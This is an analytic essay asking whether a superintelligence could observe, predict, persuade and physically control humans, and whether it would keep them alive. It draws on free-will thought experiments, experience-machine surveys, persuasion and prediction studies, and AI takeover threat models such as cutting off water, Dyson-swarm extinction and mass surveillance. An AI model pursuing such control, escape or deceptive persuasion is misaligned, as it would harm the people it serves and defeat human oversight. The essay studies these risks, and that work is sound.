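Derk Pereboom tried to avoid the dilemma with a case about a man called Joe, who is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. Joe can refrain only if a strong moral reason occurs to him. This could happen at any moment, but if it did, a device in his brain would make him cheat. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats without the device intervening. He seems responsible although he could not have avoided cheating. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, rejects all such cases, arguing that nobody can be caused to perform an action they cannot avoid, because whatever Black produced in Jones would not be Jones's action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little consensus.

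If Frankfurt is right, people's actions could still be their own under a superintelligence that stood ready to correct them but never needed to. But people would not control the result. Frankfurt himself writes that what Jones does "is not up to him". Jones is responsible for his action, but he has at best a permitted domain.

Frankfurt's verdict also applies only when Black does not intervene. If a woman agrees with her overseer on 99 percent of decisions, and the decisions are independent, her chance of making a thousand of them without interference is about 1 in 23,000. A long life without interference would require either an AI that made very few demands or a person whose choices nearly always matched its aims.

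### Control through people's own wants

An overseer could bring about that second condition deliberately. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. The controllers arrange for people to have wishes that suit the controllers, so people act willingly and don't have to be forced.

Kane's example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned rural community. Its founder, Frazier, has conditioned the members since childhood to want only what they can have, and he calls the community "the freest place on earth". Kane agrees that the members can do whatever they want, and calls this freedom of action. He denies that they have freedom of will, because the planners are the source of their purposes. On his theory, people are the ultimate source of their purposes only if some of the choices that formed their character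 were not already settled by earlier causes.

The main reply comes from compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Nobody chooses their own upbringing, and parents also try to give their children certain wants. John Martin Fischer argues that freedom depends on how a person actually comes to act. If members of the community can weigh reasons and respond to them, they may be as free as anyone else, whoever raised them. On this view, the charge against Frazier would have to be more specific, for instance that his conditioning left people unable to question it, or that his planners kept adjusting anyone who did. (Whether contentment counts for much when people have fitted their wants to narrow circumstances is a separate question.)

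Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), removes the conditioning too. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out that a particular zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about, and she assembles it atom by atom in a woman's body. Ernie grows up normally, without interference, and becomes thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later, he deliberates carefully and does what Diana planned.

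The argument's first premise is that Ernie does not act freely, because of how his zygote came to exist. The second is that he does not differ in any way that matters from anyone else who develops from a zygote in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe acts freely. Mele presents this as a serious challenge to compatibilists but does not take a side on whether they are right.

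Fischer starts his reply with an ordinary couple. Suppose they conceive an identical zygote without any plan for it, and their son grows up to deliberate and act just as Ernie does. If the son is responsible for what he does, it is hard to see how a goddess's intentions thirty years earlier could make Ernie any less responsible. On both arguments, either Ernie and the son are both responsible or neither is, so a reader's verdict will depend on which case seems clearer at the start.

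People whose AI chose their rules for the results those rules would produce, and then vanished, are in Ernie's position. By Fischer's reasoning, they could still author their own lives, since no one is steering them and their reasons are their own, but this would not give them a say in whether the planned event occurred. Diana also has perfect knowledge of a perfectly predictable universe. A planner with less than that would have to accept surprises or return to make corrections, and returning would put it in Black's position rather than Diana's.

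### The experience machine

In the discussion of *Free to Optimize*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, in his sense of the word, if one loved a real person and the other an unconscious puppet. Ord thought this was no longer a theory of fun. Their disagreement resembles one that Robert Nozick started in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

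Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. According to *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013), he thought they would refuse because they want to live their own lives and not have a machine live for them. If so, they care about more than how a life feels from the inside. When Weijers put Nozick's offer to 79 people, only 16 percent accepted.

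People might also refuse because they dislike giving up what they have. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 percent chose to leave when the story did not describe their real life outside, 13 percent when that life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

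De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the status quo, and that their refusal of Nozick's offer is not evidence that they value contact with reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard's 2025 chapter, keeps this view and adds risk aversion as another possible influence. But according to Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), each version had only 24 students, so the percentages correspond to 13, 3 and 12 people, and the unspecified life and the one in Monaco differ by a single student. And if attachment to the familiar explained everything, nearly everyone should have stayed in the machine, as nearly everyone stays out of Nozick's. But in the two versions without a prison, about half were willing to give up the only life they knew for a real one.

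Weijers tried to remove attachment to the status quo by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half outside it. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. Of 82 people, 54.5 percent said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. That is about 40 percentage points more than would accept Nozick's offer, but Weijers attributes only 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, with another 12 due to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing distractions from the story.

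Boris's machine also offers a far more enjoyable life than reality does. Cosker-Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that people may value reality and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. Cosker-Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online which one Boris should choose. Seventy-three said the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls it a serious flaw that participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, though participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

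Relationships also affect this choice. In Weijers's later experiments, 42 percent of 140 people accepted a place in a machine for themselves. When the story added that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68 percent of 101 people accepted, even though they would meet only imitations of them inside.

| Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
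| Leave the machine for an unspecified real life | 24 | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| Leave the machine for a rich life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Decide for Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 82 | about 45% |
| Decide for Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 90% |
| Enter a machine, 2018 version | 140 | 58% |
| Enter a machine after family and friends have done so | 101 | 32% |

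Most people seem to want a real life when it requires no sacrifice, but many will give it up for pleasure or when they have already lost the people they love. It is harder to tell from the answers whether they want to steer that life, because the machine takes away both reality and control. In both stories about Boris, life in the machine includes what feel like autonomous decisions, but the person never really does the things they seem to do. A participant who chose reality might have objected to the false decisions, the false friends or the tank.

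Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 percent of people would enter an experience machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that made them feel just as good, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill leaves people in the real world, where their actions still have real effects. The preference for the pill fits a wish to keep directing one's own life, but it fits a wish to stay with real friends equally well. Pills are also more familiar than experience machines, which may explain some of the difference.

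The managed town, by contrast, leaves people in touch with reality, since its wheat, its mayor and the neighbours are all real. To find out whether people mind the management itself, an experimenter could describe two real lives with the same work, friends and final wealth. In one, an AI would have made up any shortfall, and in the other, the person would have gone without. Anyone who preferred the second life would be giving up a safety net to keep control of their life, and an illusion could not explain the choice because neither life contains one.

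## Whether a superintelligence could control everything humans do

The argument's second premise holds that a superintelligence could observe and alter the conditions of any human activity. This requires less foresight than Black needed to read Jones's face or Diana needed to work out thirty years of a man's life from a single cell, but it requires much wider reach. It involves four tasks: observing people, predicting what they will do, influencing their choices, and altering the material things they depend on, such as water, seed and electricity.

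An AI that is bad at one task can sometimes achieve the same goal through another. For example, an AI that can't predict when a farmer will plant tobacco can watch the fields and pull up the seedlings, and one that can't talk the farmer out of planting can keep tobacco seed out of the shops. Evidence that people are hard to predict or persuade therefore doesn't settle whether an AI could control them.

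### Observing people

To observe everything people do, an AI would need sensors close to all of them and enough computing power to interpret the signals. The computing power needed may be surprisingly small, for example if the AI interprets only what people say aloud.

In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues estimated that people speak about 15,900 words a day. In *Are we talking less?*, Rajalakshmi (2026) interviews Mehl about a newer analysis that puts the figure at about 12,700. The newer analysis covers about 2,200 people, mostly American, in 22 studies between 2005 and 2019, and the daily average fell by 338 words each year.

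Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table assumes about 1.3 tokens per word, a price of $0.10 per million tokens and a world population of 8.2 billion.

| | 16,000 words a day | 12,700 words a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per person per day | 21,000 | 16,700 |
| Tokens per day for everyone | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cost per day | $17 million | $14 million |
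| Cost per person per year | $0.77 | $0.61 |

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagined a much fuller system, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and a human officer looks at anything suspicious. Bostrom wrote that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, but he did not claim that it had fallen that far. For 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year, roughly 180 times the higher estimate for reading speech.

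Much of that gap comes from what the illustration leaves out. It assumes that somebody has already put a microphone near every person, recorded them clearly and transcribed the speech. It also applies Western speech habits to everyone in the world, including infants, and excludes everything people do without talking.

Understanding speech would cost more than reading it once, because its meaning can depend on earlier conversations. For example, "Bring it on Thursday" means little to a listener who missed Tuesday's conversation. If the AI reread each person's previous 30 days of talk every day, the higher estimate would rise from $17 million a day to about $530 million. This still wouldn't connect what one person said with what another person did.

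Acting on the results could be harder still. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, someone or something would have to check 820,000 false alarms daily.

Current AI systems can already read conversations in bulk. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used language models and professional fact-checkers to find and assess 466,769 factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. The number of claims GPT-4o counted had a correlation of 0.87 with the number people counted. Counting claims is much easier than noticing a plot, but few governments could have paid people even to count the claims in a whole population's conversations.

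Bostrom points out that a camera around someone's neck would capture whatever they typed, even if they encrypted their messages. He also suggests that a state could build such a system and leave most of it switched off until an emergency. The state would then have the power to watch anyone living under the system, even on days when nobody was watching. Thoughts that people neither speak nor write down would stay hidden unless the AI could read brains.

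### Predicting people

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. The researchers built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In some experiments, people gambled on machines with unknown payoffs, and in others they memorised things or learned to sort objects into categories. The researchers tested Centaur on the 10 percent of participants they had kept out of the training data.

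The researchers scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialist psychological models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialist models. Centaur also did better than the specialist models when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a game that had only two in its training data.

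This is a real advance, but it still leaves a lot of doubt about each choice. Centaur is also given the person's earlier choices in the same session and a list of the options, which it would not have in everyday life. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions how to interpret Centaur's success and calls for careful examination of the data behind it. A superintelligence trying to control people wouldn't need Centaur to explain the human mind, but it would need the accuracy to carry over from button presses in experiments to decisions in areas such as farming and elections.

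Giving language models facts about a particular person has so far done little to improve their predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants, for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They told the models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education and, where available, their diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero. They also found that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that this loss has grown in newer models. Tests on ordinary chatbots may therefore understate how well a model built to predict people could do it.

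Other researchers build "digital twins", models that read many of a person's earlier answers and then answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins that were right 71.7 percent of the time on average. That is about 87.7 percent of the benchmark set by people's own consistency, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82 percent of the time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives nearly the same accuracy for a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had answered hundreds of questions about their personality, finances and reasoning.

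Much of that accuracy may come from general patterns in how people answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that a full profile improved individual accuracy only marginally, and that the twins did about as well as an ordinary statistical model trained on about 75 human responses. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models' estimates of personality from people's writing were often close to the population average. Such estimates can have a low average error and still be wrong about unusual people, whom a controller would most need to predict.

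People's life outcomes are harder to predict than their answers to questionnaires. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised in 2017 and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect, the best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and losing a job. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

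All the teams misjudged the same families, which the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) takes as a sign of an intrinsic limit on prediction. But the teams all had the same data, so their shared errors could equally mean that the data lacked something important.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) investigated by interviewing 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. When his mother found out, she brought him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. A girl, Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died, and she eventually dropped out of school.

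They divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises when the model has not found the best rule for the data it has. Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data go on to have different lives, and no better algorithm can remove it. But it is irreducible only for a fixed set of data. An AI with a microphone in Charles's basement would have known about the video games within a day. The six-year forecast failed because the events that mattered happened after data collection stopped, whereas a controller could keep collecting data.

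Chance sets a further limit, which researchers have estimated for births. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. They scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of parents that a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The best model using a survey scored 0.76, and the best using government records on millions of people scored 0.59. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.57. Asking people only whether and when they intended to have children gave 0.64.

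They then simulated a population in which luck affected whether a couple conceived in a given month, whether a pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. A model that knew everything except that luck would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey. Today's predictions can therefore improve, but some couples who look the same and want the same thing will still have different numbers of children. An AI could reduce births in a town without knowing which couples these were, by changing the supply of contraceptives or the price of housing.

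### Influencing people

Language models are now better at changing people's opinions in a text conversation than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), professional charity canvassers, and the top performers from a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people. The researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000.

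| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

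So the AI appears to persuade people by supplying a lot of information and to need little insight into the individual, which means it can shift voters on average even if it can't predict a particular voter. In the 2025 experiments, which involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points to its effect, whereas telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

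Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and AI mainly influenced people who already sympathised with the cause. In the contest with the canvassers, both tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

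Most of the effect on opinion fades within months. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI could keep talking to people, but these experiments don't show whether the effects of a hundred conversations would add up or whether people would start to ignore the AI. The participants had also agreed to take part for money, whereas someone who wanted to resist could refuse to chat.

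None of this gives an AI control over individuals. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, so most did not. But many collective decisions depend on small margins. If 55 percent of a town's voters oppose a new dam, an AI trying to get it built needs to persuade just over five in every hundred voters, and it doesn't matter which ones. The dam would then be approved even though many voters had resisted the AI's persuasion.

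These findings are difficult to extend to a superintelligence. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, even a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points. But the trend describes models that argue in text for a few minutes, and a superintelligence might influence people over years through their friends, their work and what they saw each day. The experiments don't support the idea that the right sentence could make anyone do anything, but they also don't establish a limit on what slower methods could do.

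### Altering material conditions

The AI in these studies had no physical power. Centaur predicted choices, the persuaders sent text, and people had to sign the petitions and give the money themselves. To change material conditions, an AI would need machines that move water, make goods and block roads, or people willing to do these things for it. If people still ran the power stations and repaired the robots, they could refuse to continue, as subjects can refuse a government's orders. The premise about capacity therefore requires that the AI can run and repair its machinery without people, or can always find enough people who will cooperate.

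With such machinery, it could control many activities through the few things they all depend on. If it owned the dam above the town, it could decide how much every farmer harvested by opening and closing the gates. The chemists depend on workshops, which need electricity and precision parts, and only a few factories may be able to make those parts.

Controlling an activity by restricting what it depends on works less well when those things are common. Bostrom, discussing how to stop people making dangerous weapons, notes that restricting materials fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, such as glass, metal and batteries. It would also fail to stop a choir or a conversation in a kitchen, so an AI that wanted to stop people singing would have to watch them and intervene person by person, or threaten them.

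How much a superintelligence could control depends on how many machines it had. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023) imagines an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. Such an AI could put over a hundred robots beside every living person. An AI with 80 million robots would have about one for every hundred people. It could overpower anyone it chose, but if everyone resisted at once, it would have to resort to measures that affect many people together, such as cutting off the water.

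Material control would also take time to acquire, however intelligent the AI was, because dams, mines and factories take time to build, and a better robot design does no physical work until the robot is built. This makes physical reach the least certain of the four tasks, and evidence about prediction or persuasion has little direct bearing on it.

### Chaos, variety and feedback

The most general objection to total control is that the world is too complicated for any mind to manage. Heninger and Johnson base their version on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small measurement error grows exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days.

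If an error grows at a rate λ, a forecast stays useful for roughly

T = (1/λ) ln(a/e)

where e is the initial error, a is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only about 20 more days. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also prevents perfect measurement, so some error always remains.

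Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. They argue that if chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over anyone.

A second limit is finite computation. Someone who makes 100 yes-or-no choices could make them in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different ways. A computer that checked a billion billion of these each second would need about 40,000 years to check them all for just one person. A planner can skip most possibilities, as a chess player does, but it may then skip the one that happens.

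The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a third limit in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. Suppose a gardener can point a sprinkler in any of eight compass directions, and an AI can either leave it alone or turn it halfway round. By choosing when to turn it, the AI can confine the sprinkler to four of the directions, but it can't hold it to one. In general, if no single response turns two different disturbances into the same result, then

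number of results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The AI would need eight responses to force a single result here. Eight billion people can do far more than eight things, so the AI would need an enormous range of responses to control everything they do.

A record of one yes-or-no choice by each of the world's 8.2 billion people would fit in about one gigabyte, so storing the information wouldn't be difficult. But the AI would also need a way to respond to each person separately, which again depends on its physical reach.

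Ashby's inequality also holds only under its condition, which crude actions violate. If the AI can shut off the water, that one response cancels all eight of the gardener's choices, because the garden will be dry whichever way she points the sprinkler. The AI could also reduce the variety it faces by selling only sprinklers that point in two directions.

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson gave a different answer to the problem of chaos. People handle the weather by building houses and carrying coats, without forecasting it years ahead. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it within reach of the flippers. A thermostat measures the temperature, turns the heating on if the room is too cold, and measures again. It can keep a room near 20 degrees without predicting anything, even through a winter that no forecaster could have described in advance.

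A rumour in the managed town shows how much this helps. Suppose the number of believers doubles every day, and each time the AI checks, it can change the minds of all but ten. If it checks daily, there are never more than 20 believers. If it checks every five days, there are up to 320. If it stays away for ten days, the doubling would lead to 10,240, which is more than the town's population. The AI can contain the rumour without knowing who will repeat it next, as long as it returns before the rumour has spread too far to undo.

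One reader observed that chaos can even help a controller, because a small push at the right moment can have large effects later. Another replied that the controller would have to keep pushing, since its influence would soon be lost in the same growing errors. If people's minds are chaotic in this way, a few weeks in the woods without a phone might be enough to remove an AI's influence. Someone could also make decisions by tossing a coin that the AI couldn't predict. This would defeat an AI that relied on forecasts, but an AI that was watching could respond after the coin landed.

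Feedback fails when a response comes too late. For example, an AI can't make someone forget a secret that a friend has just told them. To control quick and irreversible acts, the AI would have to predict them or remove the means beforehand. It might prevent some fires by keeping matches out of a town, but it would be harder to stop people from talking.

### Every detail or only the limits

These limits would greatly constrain an AI that wants to control every detail, such as the one in *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* that arranges for someone to sip water at 10:04:22, because it would have to foresee or correct every movement each person makes. They would constrain an AI much less if it only wants to keep results within bounds, for example by keeping the town's wheat harvest below a certain size or a certain party out of office. One commenter in that discussion suggested a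 middle case, in which an AI controls politics fairly well but can't solve some problems of coordinating people because they are beyond any finite intelligence.

The argument doesn't require the AI to control every detail. On its weak reading, people's activities continue only because the AI permits them, and the AI doesn't even have to steer them. In the sprinkler example, if the AI can only turn the sprinkler halfway round, the gardener can still guarantee that it points along the north–south line, or that it points along the east–west line. If the AI can also shut off the water, she can guarantee neither. The AI still can't choose the exact direction, but she can water her garden only if the AI permits it.

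On the strong reading, the AI actually arranges human life and the arrangement lasts. To do this, the AI must keep results within bounds for years, which requires continuous observation and enough physical reach to correct people before they get too far, but not a thirty-year forecast like Diana's.

Both readings require broad control more than precise control. A superintelligence that could stop any one person might still be unable to stop everyone at once, just as a police force that could arrest any citizen could not arrest the whole country. People keep a domain if all of them acting together can force whichever of two results they choose, so the premise has to hold against their combined efforts. An AI with few robots but full control of water and power might be able to control farming and industry against everyone's combined efforts, but not singing.

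A proof that someone works out in their head is harder to control. The AI could stop it by depriving the person of sleep or killing them, so even this happens only because the AI allows it, which is control in the weak sense. But unless the AI could act directly on the brain, it couldn't decide which theorem the person proved. If the theorem described a better engine, they would need the town's workshops to build one, and the AI could refuse them the parts.

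## Why it might keep humans alive, and which activities it would need to control

An AI that could cut off a town's water could also kill everyone in it. The argument's third premise is that a superintelligence would have reason to keep humans alive, and the fourth is that it would control what they do. These premises are connected because an AI's reason for sparing people affects what it would need to stop them from doing. Law and property among several AIs raise separate issues, so we assume for now that a single AI dominates.

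### Energy, rivals and a sliver of sunlight

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and wants something it could get more of with more energy and matter. The Sun has vastly more energy than plants, animals and people, but the AI would harvest them too, as long as they yielded more energy than it spent collecting them. Even without harvesting people, it could kill everyone by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and letting the Earth freeze.

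Soares's second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. The first might have little to fear from human armies, but a second could be a serious threat to it. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to monitor them so closely that nobody could build a rival in secret.

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), answers them with a calculation. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

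πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here R is Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres). An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would lose that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky puts the French businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth at $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't necessarily give it to any particular stranger who wants it.

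Yudkowsky stresses that this refutes only the claim that the solar system's size protects Earth. Arnault would spend the $77 if he wanted to, and an AI that wanted people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing their food would take much more, but still only part of that sunlight.

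The economic case for trade doesn't guarantee that people could pay a superintelligence for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each produces 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they work only 25 and 45 hours. But this calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land, and leaves out whether Freedonia would gain more by seizing the land and using it more productively. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their numbers fell sharply because their work was often no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

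*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the more hopeful example of bees, which people could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. Butler similarly argued that machines would look after people as people look after livestock. In both cases, the protection would last only as long as those protected were useful. Soares expects an AI to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into something more useful to it.

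The argument about sunlight also assumes that the AI would want as much energy as it could get. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This suggests that someone would eventually build an ambitious AI, but the first AI to dominate might still have modest wants. Even an AI content with one solar panel would have a reason to control some of what people do, because to stay dominant it would have to stop the company from building the next one.

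### How little it would cost to spare people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, estimated that an AI could increase its resources by only about a billionth to a trillionth by killing everyone. He argued that even a very weak preference for people to live or die would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and people spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. He thought the most likely causes were wars between AIs and killing by weak AIs that couldn't otherwise secure their position.

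An AI that spared people would lose resources mostly through delay. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), guesses that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually reach. Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) says that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and that the expansion of the universe puts another one out of reach every few years. If one is lost every three years, a year's delay would lose the AI about one part in 12 billion, which is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate.

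Even a billionth of four billion galaxies is four galaxies, and an AI might like the idea of a living Earth but prefer to have the galaxies. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, where an AI would give up a small share of its resources however much it could do with that share. He pointed out that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Human behaviour shows that a mind can care in this way, but several readers saw little reason to expect it in an AI. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35 percent that AIs would care enough to use more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keep people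 alive. He was more hopeful about trade, since distant civilisations might offer an AI something in return for keeping people alive.

If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He attributes about 15 points of that 25 percent to industrial expansion, 5 to the takeover itself and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead or drastically altered. He presents these figures as rough guesses. John Clark Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because he thinks people would fight back rather than die as a side effect of industry.

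If Levin is right that people would resist, an AI that spared them would have to make their resistance harmless. Christiano thought a very powerful AI could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader of Soares's essay suggested that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, using an amount of energy that wouldn't be large compared with what people's bodies use. This is a good answer to Soares's point that killing is easier than monitoring, because monitoring would take so few resources that even a slight preference for keeping people alive could justify it. But this argument makes survival more likely because it implies that people would be easy to control, so anyone who uses it to defend the third premise has also gone some way towards accepting the fourth.

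The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources would also leave them with very little. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a weak preference for saving people might boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which could take about a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take more resources than preserving people's bodies, so the farmers of the managed town could survive but lose their fields and river.

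### Nature reserves

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would conserve people the way people set up nature reserves for animals they could easily wipe out. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect an AI's desires to be too strange to include anything like conservation. Even if it did want to conserve people, they argue, it might not want to conserve them as they are.

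Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might find some human states of mind objectionable and create a new breed of humans without loneliness or music. People might do something similar to the wasps and flies that lay their eggs in living animals, whose larvae then eat their way out. With good enough technology, people might give the larvae an anaesthetic to use on their victims, or redesign the insects to lay their eggs in plants. People also don't protect every species. They campaign for pandas but let the gastric-brooding frog die out, and many would be glad to get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

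The companion piece *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* lists other ways an AI could care about people and still treat them badly. The AI might keep people apart so that they can't kill one another. It might govern them by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if they came to dislike those values. It might let humanity change but steer the changes towards its own odd tastes. The piece offers these as illustrations, with the expectation that none will happen. Keeping the old values in force would be control of conditions, and steering the changes would include control of preferences.

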